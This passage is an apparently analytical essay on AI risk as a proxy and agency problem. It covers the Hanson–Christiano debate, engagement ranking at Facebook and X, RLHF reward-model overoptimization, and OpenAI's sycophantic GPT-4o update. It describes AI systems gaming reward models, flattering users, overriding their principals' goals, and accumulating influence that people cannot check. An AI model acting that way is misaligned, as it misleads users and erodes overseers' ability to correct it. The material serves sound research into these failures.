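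This is a fair request, but the distinction between kinds of information helps Hanson less than it seems to. Knowing more geology than the owner doesn't by itself earn a miner a rent, but it can make it harder for the owner to tell whether an empty shaft is due to bad luck or laziness, which does raise the rent. Intelligence can therefore matter through the conditions Hanson himself lists.

Christiano also changed the story of the young monarch so that the child suffers when the king next door acquires much smarter advisers. The competition between the kingdoms becomes too complicated for a child to follow, so the child has to hand more and more decisions to advisers to keep up. Each step may be sensible given what the neighbor is doing, so comparing clever advisers with dull ones misses the problem. Hanson wanted a model of this too, since it implies that two rivals can both lose when the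 agents available to them improve.

### Armstrong on enforcement

The alignment researcher Stuart Armstrong took the example literally and looked for young monarchs whose agents had turned on them. Edward V of England was twelve when his protector deposed him and became Richard III. The ten-year-old king Athitayawong of Ayutthaya, in what is now Thailand, lost his throne to his main administrator after 36 days. Armstrong pointed out that agents have overthrown adult rulers too, and argued that economists study agents in places where courts and other institutions punish the worst betrayals. Hanson's conclusion would then hold only if such institutions could also restrain powerful AI systems.

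Hanson replied, correctly, that a few betrayals don't show that smarter agents are worse on average. It would be more useful to know whether advisers depose child rulers more often than adult ones, which we can't tell from Armstrong's list. Hanson also said that plenty of work on agency doesn't rely on enforceable contracts, and that scholars of law, sociology and politics, as well as economists, use the theory.

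But Armstrong's main point doesn't depend on the statistics. The miner's contract works because the miner can't take the gold and the mine. Wells Fargo's employees couldn't do anything comparable, and federal agencies could still make the bank pay and change its management. A theory that assumes such powers can't show that they would survive if AI systems ran much of the economy and government.

In *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, Carlier and Davidson (2020) accept part of Armstrong's objection, agreeing that enforcement could fail if AI systems became powerful very quickly. But they find it plausible that contracts would hold while the systems are about as capable as people, or if other powerful AI systems enforced the contracts. They also relay an argument from the AI risk researcher Ben Garfinkel that people would promptly stop using agents they couldn't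 hold to a contract.

Garfinkel's argument works better against a sudden revolt than against Part I. It depends on people noticing that enforcement has failed, and in Part I the systems keep them satisfied with favorable figures. At Wells Fargo, senior people noticed and still kept the sales goals for more than a decade.

### Carlier and Davidson on ordinary rents

Carlier and Davidson also asked Christiano whether the story needs enormous agency rents, and he said it doesn't. In his view, ordinary rents make AI systems collectively richer, and humans have a rival for the first time. People may be better off in absolute terms unless there is a conflict, much as Americans may gain from China's growth. But he thought they still lose, because "we care about our fraction of influence over the future" as well as about being rich.

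An invented example shows how both can happen. Suppose humans start with wealth of 100, which grows by 2% a year, and AI systems start with 1, which grows by 10% a year because they reinvest what they earn. After 61 years, each side has about 335. Humans are more than three times as rich as at the start, but their share of the total has fallen from 99% to half. This can happen without any single principal suffering an unusual loss.

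On this reading, most of the damage happens outside the relationship that economists model. Carlier and Davidson compare it to an employee spending honestly earned wages on a gun and later shooting the employer. The agency problem covers the wages but not the shooting, so economists can't use research on the size of rents to predict what AI systems will do with them.

Christiano's answer meets Hanson's objection partly by making the story milder. In the original essay, proxies stop tracking what they were meant to measure, police coerce citizens, and companies turn to extortion and theft, which hardly sounds like a world where everybody is better off in absolute terms. Carlier and Davidson concede that, without further clarification, Hanson's interpretation was reasonable. They also report Garfinkel's observation that since the industrial revolution people seem to have used more proxies and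 optimized them harder while life has improved, which counts against the harsher version.

They then examined what could be learned from existing models about an agent smarter than its principal. After searching widely and asking several contract theorists, they found only two papers in which the principal is less rational than the agent. The economist Takuro Yamashita told them that economists could model such cases but mostly hadn't, because the questions they studied required a fallible agent. For example, researchers who study exploitative contracts usually look at an ordinary person dealing with a more sophisticated firm. Hanson appeals to a large literature, but its thousands of papers on agents are weak evidence on this question if almost none of them model an agent smarter than its principal.

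Carlier and Davidson also warn that the models are brittle, because small changes in the assumptions can completely change the best contract. The miner's rent, for example, tripled when slacking became harder to detect. They doubt there will ever be one general answer about the size of AI agents' rents.

Some disasters come from actions the principal never thought of. Carlier and Davidson asked the economist Daniel Garrett about a hypothetical AI system that controls the climate. Suppose someone rewards it for reducing carbon dioxide, expecting it to capture the gas, but it instead finds a chemical reaction that would kill everyone. A model of this is easy to write down, and Garrett suggested that economists pay little attention to such cases because the conclusion is so immediate. He warned against taking their silence as evidence that these disasters can't happen.

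Hanson objected in the comments that real principals are often unaware of what their agents might do. He argued that models without such surprises must already explain most agency problems reasonably well, because economists would otherwise have built models that include them. He added that a model with an obvious conclusion can still be useful, since supply and demand is also simple. He thought people who wanted models of unaware principals had a mild duty to build some.

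Hanson is probably right that such models would be worth having. They could show how fast losses grow as an agent discovers more unexpected actions, or how much a principal should pay for advice about them. But they couldn't establish how many dangerous actions exist, because the modeler has to assume that number. Carlier and Davidson seem right to conclude that the research neither refutes Christiano's story nor provides much evidence for it, and that better models could at least help estimate the rents.

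The rents matter because Hanson and Christiano agree that AI systems would get rich from them. If owners took everything the systems produced beyond their running costs, the systems would have nothing to accumulate. Carlier and Davidson first wrote that agents would inevitably get some rents, but changed this to say that they "could" after Wei Dai pointed to a standard model in which monitoring is imperfect and agents get no rent.

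### AI agents as an agency problem in 2025 and 2026

Hanson's advice to wait is more dated than the rest of the argument. In 2019 nobody could hire an AI agent to run a project. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) begins with OpenAI's January 2025 release of Operator, an agent that orders groceries and books flights through a web browser. Researchers who study AI systems as agents in the economic sense now have real ones to study.

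Some recent economics supports Hanson. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, note that most people dislike work, while developers can in principle give an AI agent goals that leave it no reason to shirk. If the miner doesn't mind working, the owner doesn't need to pay a bonus for effort, and the $30 rent disappears. The most familiar source of agency rents might therefore be weaker for AI than for humans.

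Hadfield and Koh still see an agency problem. Developers specify rewards that leave things out, much as contracts do, and the AI agents' resulting goals are opaque, so "we cannot be sure what they are optimizing." An earlier paper by Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, proposed the theory of incomplete contracts as a framework for alignment. Kolt, like Hadfield and Koh, discusses an instruction to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. A human employee would understand that this excludes fraud, but an AI agent might not, and the person giving the instruction can't list every forbidden method.

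The usual remedies are also harder to apply to an agent with unknown goals. The owner can motivate the miner with a bonus because everyone knows that miners want money. Rauba and colleagues argue that developers should borrow such remedies from economics, including audits, reputation systems and rewards that make honesty worthwhile. They sort deceptive behavior by AI models into the economists' categories of hidden information and hidden action. A misaligned model might conceal what kind of agent it is until its developer releases it, or it might secretly work against its user afterward.

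These categories fit quite well, but we still don't know what the agent wants. Rauba and colleagues reply to a related doubt by saying that it is natural to treat language models as rational because developers explicitly train them to optimize objectives. But a system trained on an objective may not adopt it, and their own argument relies on models that have acquired other goals. A reward designed for goals the model doesn't have could fail or make matters worse.

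There is little direct evidence on Hanson's central question, whether smarter agents serve their principals worse. Phelps and Ranson described one early experiment in a comment below Hanson's post. In a simple online shopping task in 2023, agents built on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both overrode their principal's objectives. GPT-4, the more capable model, stuck more rigidly to its earlier training. A comparison of two models on one task can't establish a trend.

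The case for a special problem with AI is stronger on monitoring. Kolt thinks that agency theory describes the problem well, but that its standard solutions of incentives, monitoring and enforcement might not work on agents that make uninterpretable decisions at great speed and scale. Rauba and colleagues point out that once checking an agent's work takes longer than doing it, a person gains nothing by delegating and then checking. Many people will presumably delegate anyway and check less. Hanson lists hidden actions and noisy evidence of effort among the things that make agency harder, so an economist can accept this argument without believing that intelligence is harmful in itself.

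Carlier and Davidson expected competition to limit rents, because anyone can copy an AI system and offer it for hire, whereas a skilled worker takes years to train. But Hadfield and Koh review studies in which independent pricing algorithms learned to keep prices above the competitive level, both in laboratory simulations and in real markets. Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes, so a principal who hires ten of them may not get ten independent opinions. Both findings concern coordination among agents, another of Hanson's conditions.

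Hanson's objection succeeds against the version of the story in which AI agents ruin their principals simply because they are smart. It is much weaker against the version Christiano gave to Carlier and Davidson, in which fairly ordinary rents accumulate and people can't check or restrain the agents that hold those rents. Neither side has produced the model Hanson asked for, in which a principal can't understand the agent and has to compete with other principals in the same position.

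The law will partly determine whether AI systems can accumulate assets. Hadfield and Koh describe one arrangement in which every AI agent has a registered human or company that is responsible for its actions. They also discuss making an agent a legal person that could be sued in its own name, which would need its own assets so that courts could seize them to pay damages. Letting AI agents own assets would also give them a legal way to keep their rents.

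## Engagement ranking on Facebook and other platforms

By the time Hanson and Christiano disagreed in 2019, social media companies had already spent years using machine learning to increase engagement, such as clicks, viewing time, comments and shares. When someone opens Facebook, X or TikTok, a program called a recommender system chooses which posts to show that person and in what order. The companies want people to find the service worthwhile and keep coming back, but that is hard to measure from day to day. Engagement is easy to measure, so they rank posts mainly by that.

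### How predictions become a ranking

For each post it could show, the system estimates from past behavior how likely this particular user is to like it, react to it or comment on it. It multiplies each probability by a weight, adds up the results and puts the highest totals first:

score = (like weight × chance of a like) + (reaction weight × chance of an emoji reaction) + (comment weight × chance of a comment)

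Real systems use more terms. In April 2023, Twitter's system predicted ten kinds of engagement, including replying to a tweet and lingering on it for at least two minutes (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*).

The choice of weights can change the order, as in this invented example:

| | Friend's holiday photo | Political argument |
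|---|---|---|
| Chance of a like | 30% | 5% |
| Chance of an emoji reaction | 5% | 5% |
| Chance of a comment | 1% | 3% |
| Score if every action counts 1 | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| Score with weights of 1, 5 and 30 | 0.85 | 1.20 |

The photo scores much higher than the argument if every action counts the same. With the other weights, the argument ranks first, even though the user is no more likely to respond to it than before. A machine learning model estimates the percentages, but people at the company choose the weights, much as managers choose what to pay a bonus for.

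Facebook's feed was once chronological, and some employees still wondered whether ranking was an improvement. Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin, in *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, describe an internal presentation from May 2018 titled "Is Ranking Good?" Its author answered "Probably," because people used Facebook less as soon as the company turned ranking off. But the employee also thought ranking had made friendship less meaningful. If the system hides posts from people you have little in common with, accepting a friend request has almost no effect on what you see, so it no longer shows that you care about the person. Some colleagues disagreed in the comments.

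### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018 Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the News Feed would favor interaction with friends and family over professionally made content, especially video. He said research had found passive viewing worse for people's well-being, and he expected people to spend less time on Facebook. The company called its new target "meaningful social interactions," or MSI.

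Using leaked internal documents, Hagey and Horwitz (2021) reported a second motive in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and staff feared that users might eventually leave. The two motives were compatible. One employee said in a training video that people "will probably leave the app if it's bad for them."

MSI was a more carefully designed proxy than viewing time. According to a report on the website of KEYT, a California television station, Facebook surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which interactions they found meaningful. Respondents cared more about whom they were interacting with than about the type of interaction, which helped the company set its weights for different relationships.

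In the resulting point system, a like was worth 1 point. An emoji reaction or a reshare without text was worth 5, and a significant comment or reshare was worth 30. The system then multiplied these points by a factor that depended on whether the people involved were friends, strangers or members of the same group.

The change mostly worked by the company's own measures. Tests in August 2018 showed that people spent less time on Facebook, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but comments were falling more slowly and the number of daily users had mostly improved. Users also found posts from close connections more meaningful. But in surveys that summer, many users felt the quality of their feeds had declined.

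The new weights also affected publishers and political parties. That fall, Jonah Peretti, who ran the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that divisive posts were going viral while self-care articles and animal stories struggled. One successful post, a list of things that white people are supposedly guilty of saying, had drawn 16,000 comments, many from people arguing about race. Spanish parties told Facebook's researchers that they tried not to attack their opponents so harshly, but "you use what works." A Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative because of the change.

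These people had an interest in blaming Facebook. BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen 13% in the first half of 2018, and a party that attacks its opponents may want to blame an algorithm for it. But Facebook's own data scientists reached a similar conclusion, writing that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were "inordinately prevalent among reshares."

That is good evidence that the formula rewarded divisive posts, but much weaker evidence that it divided the public. Even *Facebook Executives Shut Down Efforts to Make the Site Less Divisive* (The Wall Street Journal, 2020), which is critical of the company, notes that Americans were drifting apart on fundamental issues well before social media existed.

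### What Facebook changed and what it declined to change

Facebook began giving extra weight to emoji reactions, which include "love" and "angry," in 2017, before MSI, according to The Washington Post's *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*. An employee had warned that favoring controversial posts might let in more spam, abuse and clickbait. In 2019 the company's data scientists confirmed that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity and low-quality news, according to an excerpt of the article reprinted by Machine Learning Times. By September 2020 a reaction was worth between 0 and 2 points, according to *How Facebook Fills the Feed*.

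Changing the reaction weight might not have been enough. In the invented example, suppose all the reactions to the political argument are angry and the company stops counting angry reactions. Most of the argument's points come from comments, so its score falls only from 1.20 to 0.95, still above the photo's 0.85.

Facebook's data scientists eventually focused on a part of the formula called "downstream MSI." It promoted posts that people were likely to share or comment on further down a chain of reshares, where readers often don't know the original author. In early tests, reducing it for posts about health and civic matters limited the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, proposed extending the change to other subjects. After presenting the idea to Zuckerberg that April, she told colleagues that he was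 open to testing it, but "we wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact."

Under that condition, Facebook's researchers could fix the proxy, MSI, only if the fix didn't lower the MSI score. They had proposed the change because the formula was rewarding falsehood and anger, although Facebook had adopted it to improve people's well-being (and to keep them from leaving). In August 2021 the company said it was gradually expanding tests that gave less weight to how likely people were to comment on or share political posts.

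In the 2019 story, people fail to repair their proxies because the problems become too complicated for human reasoning. This was partly true at Facebook, where James Barnes, a former employee, said the platform had become so complex that the company didn't understand how the change might backfire. But within about two years its staff had found much of the cause and tested a remedy, and the main obstacle was the priority that management gave to engagement. In this respect Facebook resembles Wells Fargo with its sales goals.

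### What Twitter users said they wanted

Facebook's surveys suggested that people could engage with a feed while thinking it had become worse. Milli and colleagues looked for a similar gap between engagement and opinion on Twitter, without the company's help. In February 2023 they recruited 806 users, who installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter's ranking would have shown them. The researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from accounts each person followed. Participants then answered questions about every tweet, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

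The table gives the differences between Twitter's ranking and the chronological list in standard deviations, a unit based on how much answers typically vary. A difference of 0.2 usually counts as small.

| | Twitter's ranking compared with chronological order |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed in political tweets | +0.75 |
| Hostility toward the reader's political opponents or allies | +0.24 |
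| Readers' feelings toward the other side | −0.17 |
| Whether readers wanted such tweets | +0.06 |
| Whether readers wanted such political tweets | −0.18 |

So users liked the ranked tweets slightly better overall, but liked the ranked political tweets less. Twitter's own randomized tests had found that people spent more time on the platform with the ranking than without it. For political tweets, at least, the ranking seemed to serve what economists call revealed preferences, which are inferred from what people do, at the expense of stated preferences, which are what people say they want.

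Milli and colleagues then re-sorted each person's twenty or so tweets by those answers. The ten highest-ranked tweets expressed more happiness, less anger and less partisanship. The drop in partisanship came almost entirely from including fewer tweets from the other side, while attacks on the other side were about as common as before. Stated preferences are therefore also a proxy, and ranking by them can favor a pleasant, one-sided feed. The one-sidedness largely disappeared when the researchers broke ties in favor of less hostile tweets.

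The pool of tweets was small, and Twitter's system had picked about half of them for engagement, so these results may not predict what a full feed based on stated preferences would look like. The participants were also younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general.

### Experiments on feeds and political attitudes

Milli and colleagues asked people about their feelings right after each tweet, so their study can't show whether those feelings last. Larger experiments have looked for lasting effects on affective polarization, meaning dislike of the other party compared with one's own. Researchers usually measure it by asking people to rate each party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

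For three months around the 2020 American election, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues worked with Facebook's parent company, now called Meta, to give some Facebook and Instagram users chronological feeds. They reported in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (2023) that these users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content, though on Facebook they also saw less uncivil content. The users' polarization and political knowledge did not change significantly.

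Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, tested the popular theory that people become polarized because they mostly hear from their own side. In an experiment with 23,377 Facebook users, they cut the share of posts from like-minded sources to 36%, compared with 54% in the control group. They found no measurable effect on any of eight attitudes and could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more. One reason may be that only about 7% of the median user's feed was political.

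In a separate experiment lasting a few months, Guess and colleagues removed reshares, which Facebook's researchers had blamed for spreading toxic content. According to *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023), removing them reduced the share of untrustworthy news sources from 6.2% to 2.5% but had no significant effect on polarization. Facebook's researchers therefore seem to have been right about the kind of content reshares spread.

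The ordinary feed also changed during these experiments. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that Meta made 63 emergency changes to limit false claims about voter fraud after the election. They estimate that the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24%. Guess and colleagues compared chronological feeds with this temporarily cleaner feed, so their results probably made the usual algorithm look better at filtering out bad sources than it was. It is less clear whether the changes could have hidden an effect on polarization.

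The academics who led the project offered other explanations in *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics. Three months may have been too short, or the platforms may already have been around for too long.

Another limitation is that these experiments changed feeds only for selected individuals, while everyone else kept the normal one. A political party that has learned to write harsh posts won't stop because a few thousand readers see fewer of them. If engagement ranking does most of its harm by changing what publishers and politicians produce, as Facebook's internal evidence suggests, experiments of this kind will miss most of that harm.

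Researchers have since used browser extensions to rearrange feeds without the companies' cooperation. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used a language model to find posts that expressed hostility toward the other party or support for undemocratic practices. For a week, they moved these posts down in some X users' feeds and added more of them to other users' feeds. Among the 1,256 people who finished the study, those who saw fewer of these posts rated the other party about 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group did, and those who saw more rated it about 2.5 degrees colder than theirs did. Engagement did not change significantly in either group.

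Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, tested five alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months around the 2024 election. One promoted posts showing qualities such as compassion or reasoning and demoted insults and outrage. Another added news from credible and politically varied sources. The study had 9,386 participants and found small effects across the five rankings together:

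| Outcome | Average effect |
|---|---|
| Gap between ratings of own party and other party | 1.5 degrees smaller |
| Time on Facebook | 0.37 minutes a day less |
| Time on Reddit | 0.20 minutes a day less |
| Time on X | 0.32 minutes a day more |
| Users' experience of the platforms | 0.038 standard deviations worse |

The effect on polarization is small enough to doubt on its own, particularly since Stray and colleagues tested ten main outcomes. But the estimates for all five rankings point in the same direction, and Piccardi and colleagues had found an effect of similar size. The rankings also changed feeds only on desktop computers, while most people use social media mainly on their phones. The worse experiences came mostly from adding news and from adding posts that challenge political stereotypes, so a less polarizing feed can evidently be less pleasant to use.

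### Switching the algorithm on and off

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, found a possible reason why chronological feeds had so little effect in 2020. In summer 2023 they randomly assigned X users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the study. Some participants had been using the algorithmic feed beforehand and others the chronological one, so the researchers could measure the effect of switching the algorithm on separately from the effect of switching it off.

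| Change in percentage points | Switching on | Switching off |
|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Prioritized issues important to Republicans | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considered the investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Followed any conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All the effects of switching X's algorithm on were statistically significant, but none of the effects of switching it off were. The algorithm showed people more posts by conservative activists, and some users began following those activists. People who already followed such accounts kept seeing their posts after the algorithm was switched off. An experiment that only switches an algorithm off could therefore miss an effect the algorithm has already had.

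The comparison is imperfect because people who had chosen the chronological feed before the study were older, better educated and more interested in hard news, and they may also have differed in ways the study didn't record. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for the recorded differences and still found the asymmetry. They found no effect on affective polarization or party loyalty in either direction.

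### Do recommender systems change what people want?

The computer scientist Stuart Russell argued in his 2019 book *Human Compatible* that a system that maximizes clicks can succeed by changing its users as well as by showing them what they already like. In particular, it can make them more predictable, and Russell suggested that people with more extreme political views are easier to predict.

Whether this serves a system's objective depends on the period the objective covers. Suppose a user sees 100 posts a month and clicks on 10 of them if they are calm. If they are angry, the user clicks on only 8 in the first month but develops a taste for them and clicks on 15 a month from then on. A system that maximizes only the chance of the next click will keep showing calm posts and get 30 clicks in three months, while one that maximizes clicks over all three months will show angry posts and get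 38.

The ranking formula described earlier scores a post only by the user's predicted next response, so it doesn't select posts to increase later clicks. But the company's experiments can still favor rankings that do. As Milli and colleagues note, platforms test different rankings and look for those that keep users coming back. If a test lasts long enough, a ranking that happens to give people a taste for angry posts will win, even if nobody intended that or knows why.

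There is fairly good evidence that engagement ranking serves impulses people already have. Twitter's ranking system showed users political tweets they said they didn't want, and it kept them on the platform longer. Existing impulses could explain both results without any change in users' preferences.

Gauthier and colleagues provide the best evidence here that an algorithm also changes people. But an opinion about a criminal investigation is different from a taste for a kind of post, and reading new arguments can change such an opinion in the ordinary way. Part of the lasting effect may also come from the accounts people follow, since someone who follows an activist on impulse will keep seeing the activist's posts without having changed much.

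Russell's claim also requires that users become easier to predict and that this helps explain why the ranking succeeds. None of these experiments measured predictability. Researchers could measure it by randomly assigning new users to ranked or chronological feeds for several months, then showing both groups the same posts and comparing how well a model predicts their clicks. Russell's mechanism is plausible and fits what companies optimize, but the step about predictability remains conjecture. The X experiment doesn't support the idea that ranking makes users more predictable by making them more extreme, since opinions shifted without any detectable increase in polarization.

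### Machine learning inside a metric-driven company

Engagement ranking is the only one of the historical cases in which machine learning already did much of the optimizing. Police commanders and hospital managers had to think of ways to raise a score themselves. Facebook's system found the posts that would raise engagement, and publishers and political parties learned to supply more of them. But people still had to come up with anything new, because the system could only choose among posts they had written, whereas the systems in Christiano's story can search for new strategies themselves.

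These systems also weren't especially powerful optimizers. Four of the five alternatives to X's ranking appeared to increase the time people spent on the site, which suggests that X's ranking wasn't the best possible one for keeping them there. X may have been maximizing something else, such as advertising revenue, but Stray and colleagues reasonably conclude that a platform doesn't always have to give up engagement to do less harm. In Part I, by contrast, much of the danger comes from systems that are extremely good at reaching their targets.

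Alignment researchers could borrow several methods from this work, such as randomly assigning people to different objectives and then measuring outcomes that neither objective includes. Thatcher's government could not give half the country a different monetary target, but a company that releases an AI assistant can easily give half its users a different version. The company could also ask users later, when they have had time to think, whether the assistant's help was worth having, which would be a useful check on chatbots tuned to immediate approval. Those answers would still need checking against something else, since Twitter users' stated preferences favored their own side.

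Researchers can learn little from randomizing individuals about changes that affect everybody at once. If one company's AI system starts winning contracts by misleading customers, its competitors may have to do the same, and a comparison between two groups of customers would not detect that. Changing the system for entire countries or markets would be a closer test. Facebook had already made its downstream change more broadly in a few countries, such as Ethiopia and Myanmar, which could in principle have allowed a comparison between countries.

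The social media cases are also much easier to reverse than the last stage of the 2019 story. Facebook's users could tell that their feeds had become worse, its staff could find out why, and the company could lower the ranking weights. This fits the AI risk researcher Carl Shulman's view that people would reverse click-maximization. But Facebook also withdrew some changes that had helped. Bagchi and colleagues cite employees who say it dropped its post-election safeguards for the sake of growth.

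Outside researchers could study X without the company's permission because a feed has to appear on the user's screen, where a browser extension can record it. The public could not collect comparable data on much of the activity in Christiano's story, such as lobbying regulators or deciding which complaints the police record.

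## Language models trained on ratings and test scores

Large language models are the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Unlike a social media feed, they write their own material, so training can lead them to phrasings, arguments and tricks that no person supplied. Developers need a score to train them on. Most questions people ask a chatbot have no answer key, so developers rely heavily on human ratings for those. They can use automatic tests for computer programs and other work that a machine can check. Ratings and tests are both proxies, and both have failed in fairly familiar ways.

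### Training on human ratings

Language models are usually trained on ratings through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), one of the main methods for training AI on a proxy. Christiano, who wrote the 2019 story, had also helped invent RLHF at OpenAI, as Patel (2026) notes in introducing the interview *Paul Christiano*.

Developers start with a model that has learned to predict text and to imitate good sample answers. They give it a prompt, collect two answers and ask a person which is better. Nobody could afford to have people judge every answer that training produces, so a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. It gives each answer a score, and a standard formula converts the difference between two scores into a probability:

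chance that a person prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If answer A scores 2 and answer B scores 1, the reward model predicts about a 73% chance that a person will prefer A. Training adjusts the reward model until its predictions fit the choices people made. The language model then generates new answers, the reward model scores them, and further training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

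A person's choice is a proxy for the quality of the answer, and the reward model's score is a proxy for that choice.

### How quality rose and then fell

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when developers optimize heavily against the second proxy. Human judgments were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a large reward model in place of human judges. They called it the gold model and treated its scores as the truth. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained much smaller reward models on those labels. They then optimized language models from the GPT-3 family against a small reward model and tracked the scores the gold model gave them.

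The researchers optimized for the small model's score in two ways. In best-of-*n*, the language model writes *n* answers and the researchers keep the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself. With both methods, the small model's score kept rising, but the gold score rose at first and then fell.

For best-of-*n*, a simple formula fits the gold score:

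gold score = d × (a − b × d)

Here *d* measures how far the selected answers have moved from the ones the model would ordinarily give, and for best-of-*n* it depends only on *n* (d² = log n − (n − 1)/n). The number *a* reflects how fast quality improves at first, and *b* how fast the reward model's mistakes catch up. Quality peaks at d = a/2b. With invented values of 1 for *a* and 0.25 for *b*, the formula gives:

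| Answers to choose from | Gold score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.83 |
| 150 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 0.66 |

Gao and colleagues chose the formula after searches of up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for searches of 60,000. This is much better evidence for the formula than if they had fitted it to all the results afterward.

Gao and colleagues mostly blame the fall on the extremal form of Goodhart's law. For example, longer answers might always be better in the data a reward model learned from. The reward model then keeps giving longer answers higher scores after the extra words have stopped helping. Gao and colleagues had seen optimized models write very long answers where people would have preferred a short one. Selecting for luck can't explain the fall, because in the simple bell-curve case a higher score still means a higher expected value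 for the goal.

Larger reward models and more comparisons both helped, although with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons a reward model did little better than guessing. The larger of the two language models tested didn't overoptimize more than the smaller one, even though a larger model might be expected to be more likely to find the reward model's weak spots. Penalizing the language model for moving too far from its starting point, a common precaution, had about the same effect as stopping early.

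Stopping early works well if the developer knows where the peak is. Gao and colleagues could locate it because they had the gold model. An ordinary developer has only the small model's score, which keeps rising past the peak, and so has to ask people again whether the answers are getting worse.

The experiment also leaves out the first proxy, human judgment, since the gold model is right by definition. People can misjudge what they see. In an earlier experiment on human feedback, a robotic hand learned only to appear to grasp a ball, and a reward model that perfectly predicted the judges' ratings would have reproduced their mistake. Gao and colleagues also warned that their models were too weak to manipulate the reward model actively, and that their formulas might no longer hold once models could.

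### What later research changed

One popular improvement is to train several reward models and combine their scores, which Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) found helpful in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. The models make somewhat different mistakes, so an answer that exploits a weakness in one is less likely to impress the others. Combining scores doesn't help with mistakes that all the models share, and Eisenstein and colleagues later wrote in the title of a paper that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking." Other researchers dropped the separate reward model and trained directly on the comparisons, but quality still rose and then fell.

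Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much optimization a given amount of human feedback can support. In their model, the largest possible improvement is roughly proportional to

√(the smaller of K and log M)

where *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* is the amount of optimization, measured as d² in the formula above. Once *K* exceeds log *M*, more optimization can't help and may do harm.

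They tested the part about data with a gold model of 70 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The square root of log *M* explained about 99% of the variation in the best achievable score for their smallest reward model, while a straight line in *M* explained 57%. The pattern held when they added enough noise to reverse a third of the labels.

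More feedback therefore helps, but very slowly. In the simplest form of the law, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the possible improvement by only about 40%. In Christiano's repair step, people keep improving their proxies. One of the most obvious ways to do this is to collect more ratings of the same kind, which seems to bring steeply diminishing returns. But Aouad and colleagues also used a model in place of human judges, and their theory assumes that someone chooses the comparisons in advance. People who look for the reward model's current mistakes and ask about those might do better.

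### The flattering GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually detailed account of the company's own proxy failure.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, such as whether answers are correct, safe and helpful, and gives each a weight. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also included changes meant to make better use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

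Changes that are harmless separately can be harmful together. Suppose a frank answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 from users, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If users' ratings count 0.3 times as much as the main signal, the frank answer wins by 0.95 to 0.87. If they count 0.6 times as much, the flattering answer wins by 1.14 to 1.10. So if users' ratings start with no weight and two changes each add 0.3, either change would pass a test on its own, but both together would make the flattering answer score higher.

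The finished update also generally did well in OpenAI's offline evaluations, which run a model through fixed sets of questions. None of the offline evaluations required for a launch tracked sycophancy, although some of the company's researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance. OpenAI then gave the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it, judging by their thumbs-up ratings, their preferences between answers and how much they used the model.

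That trial was a weak check because it measured much the same thing as the new training signal. The model had learned to please users, and the trial measured whether users were pleased. In Chicago, by contrast, pupils took a second test that their teachers had no reason to corrupt.

The best warning came from what OpenAI's staff informally call "vibe checks," in which they spend time talking to each new model before its launch. Some expert testers said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI gave the model's good numbers more weight than a few people's unease, which it later called "the wrong call."

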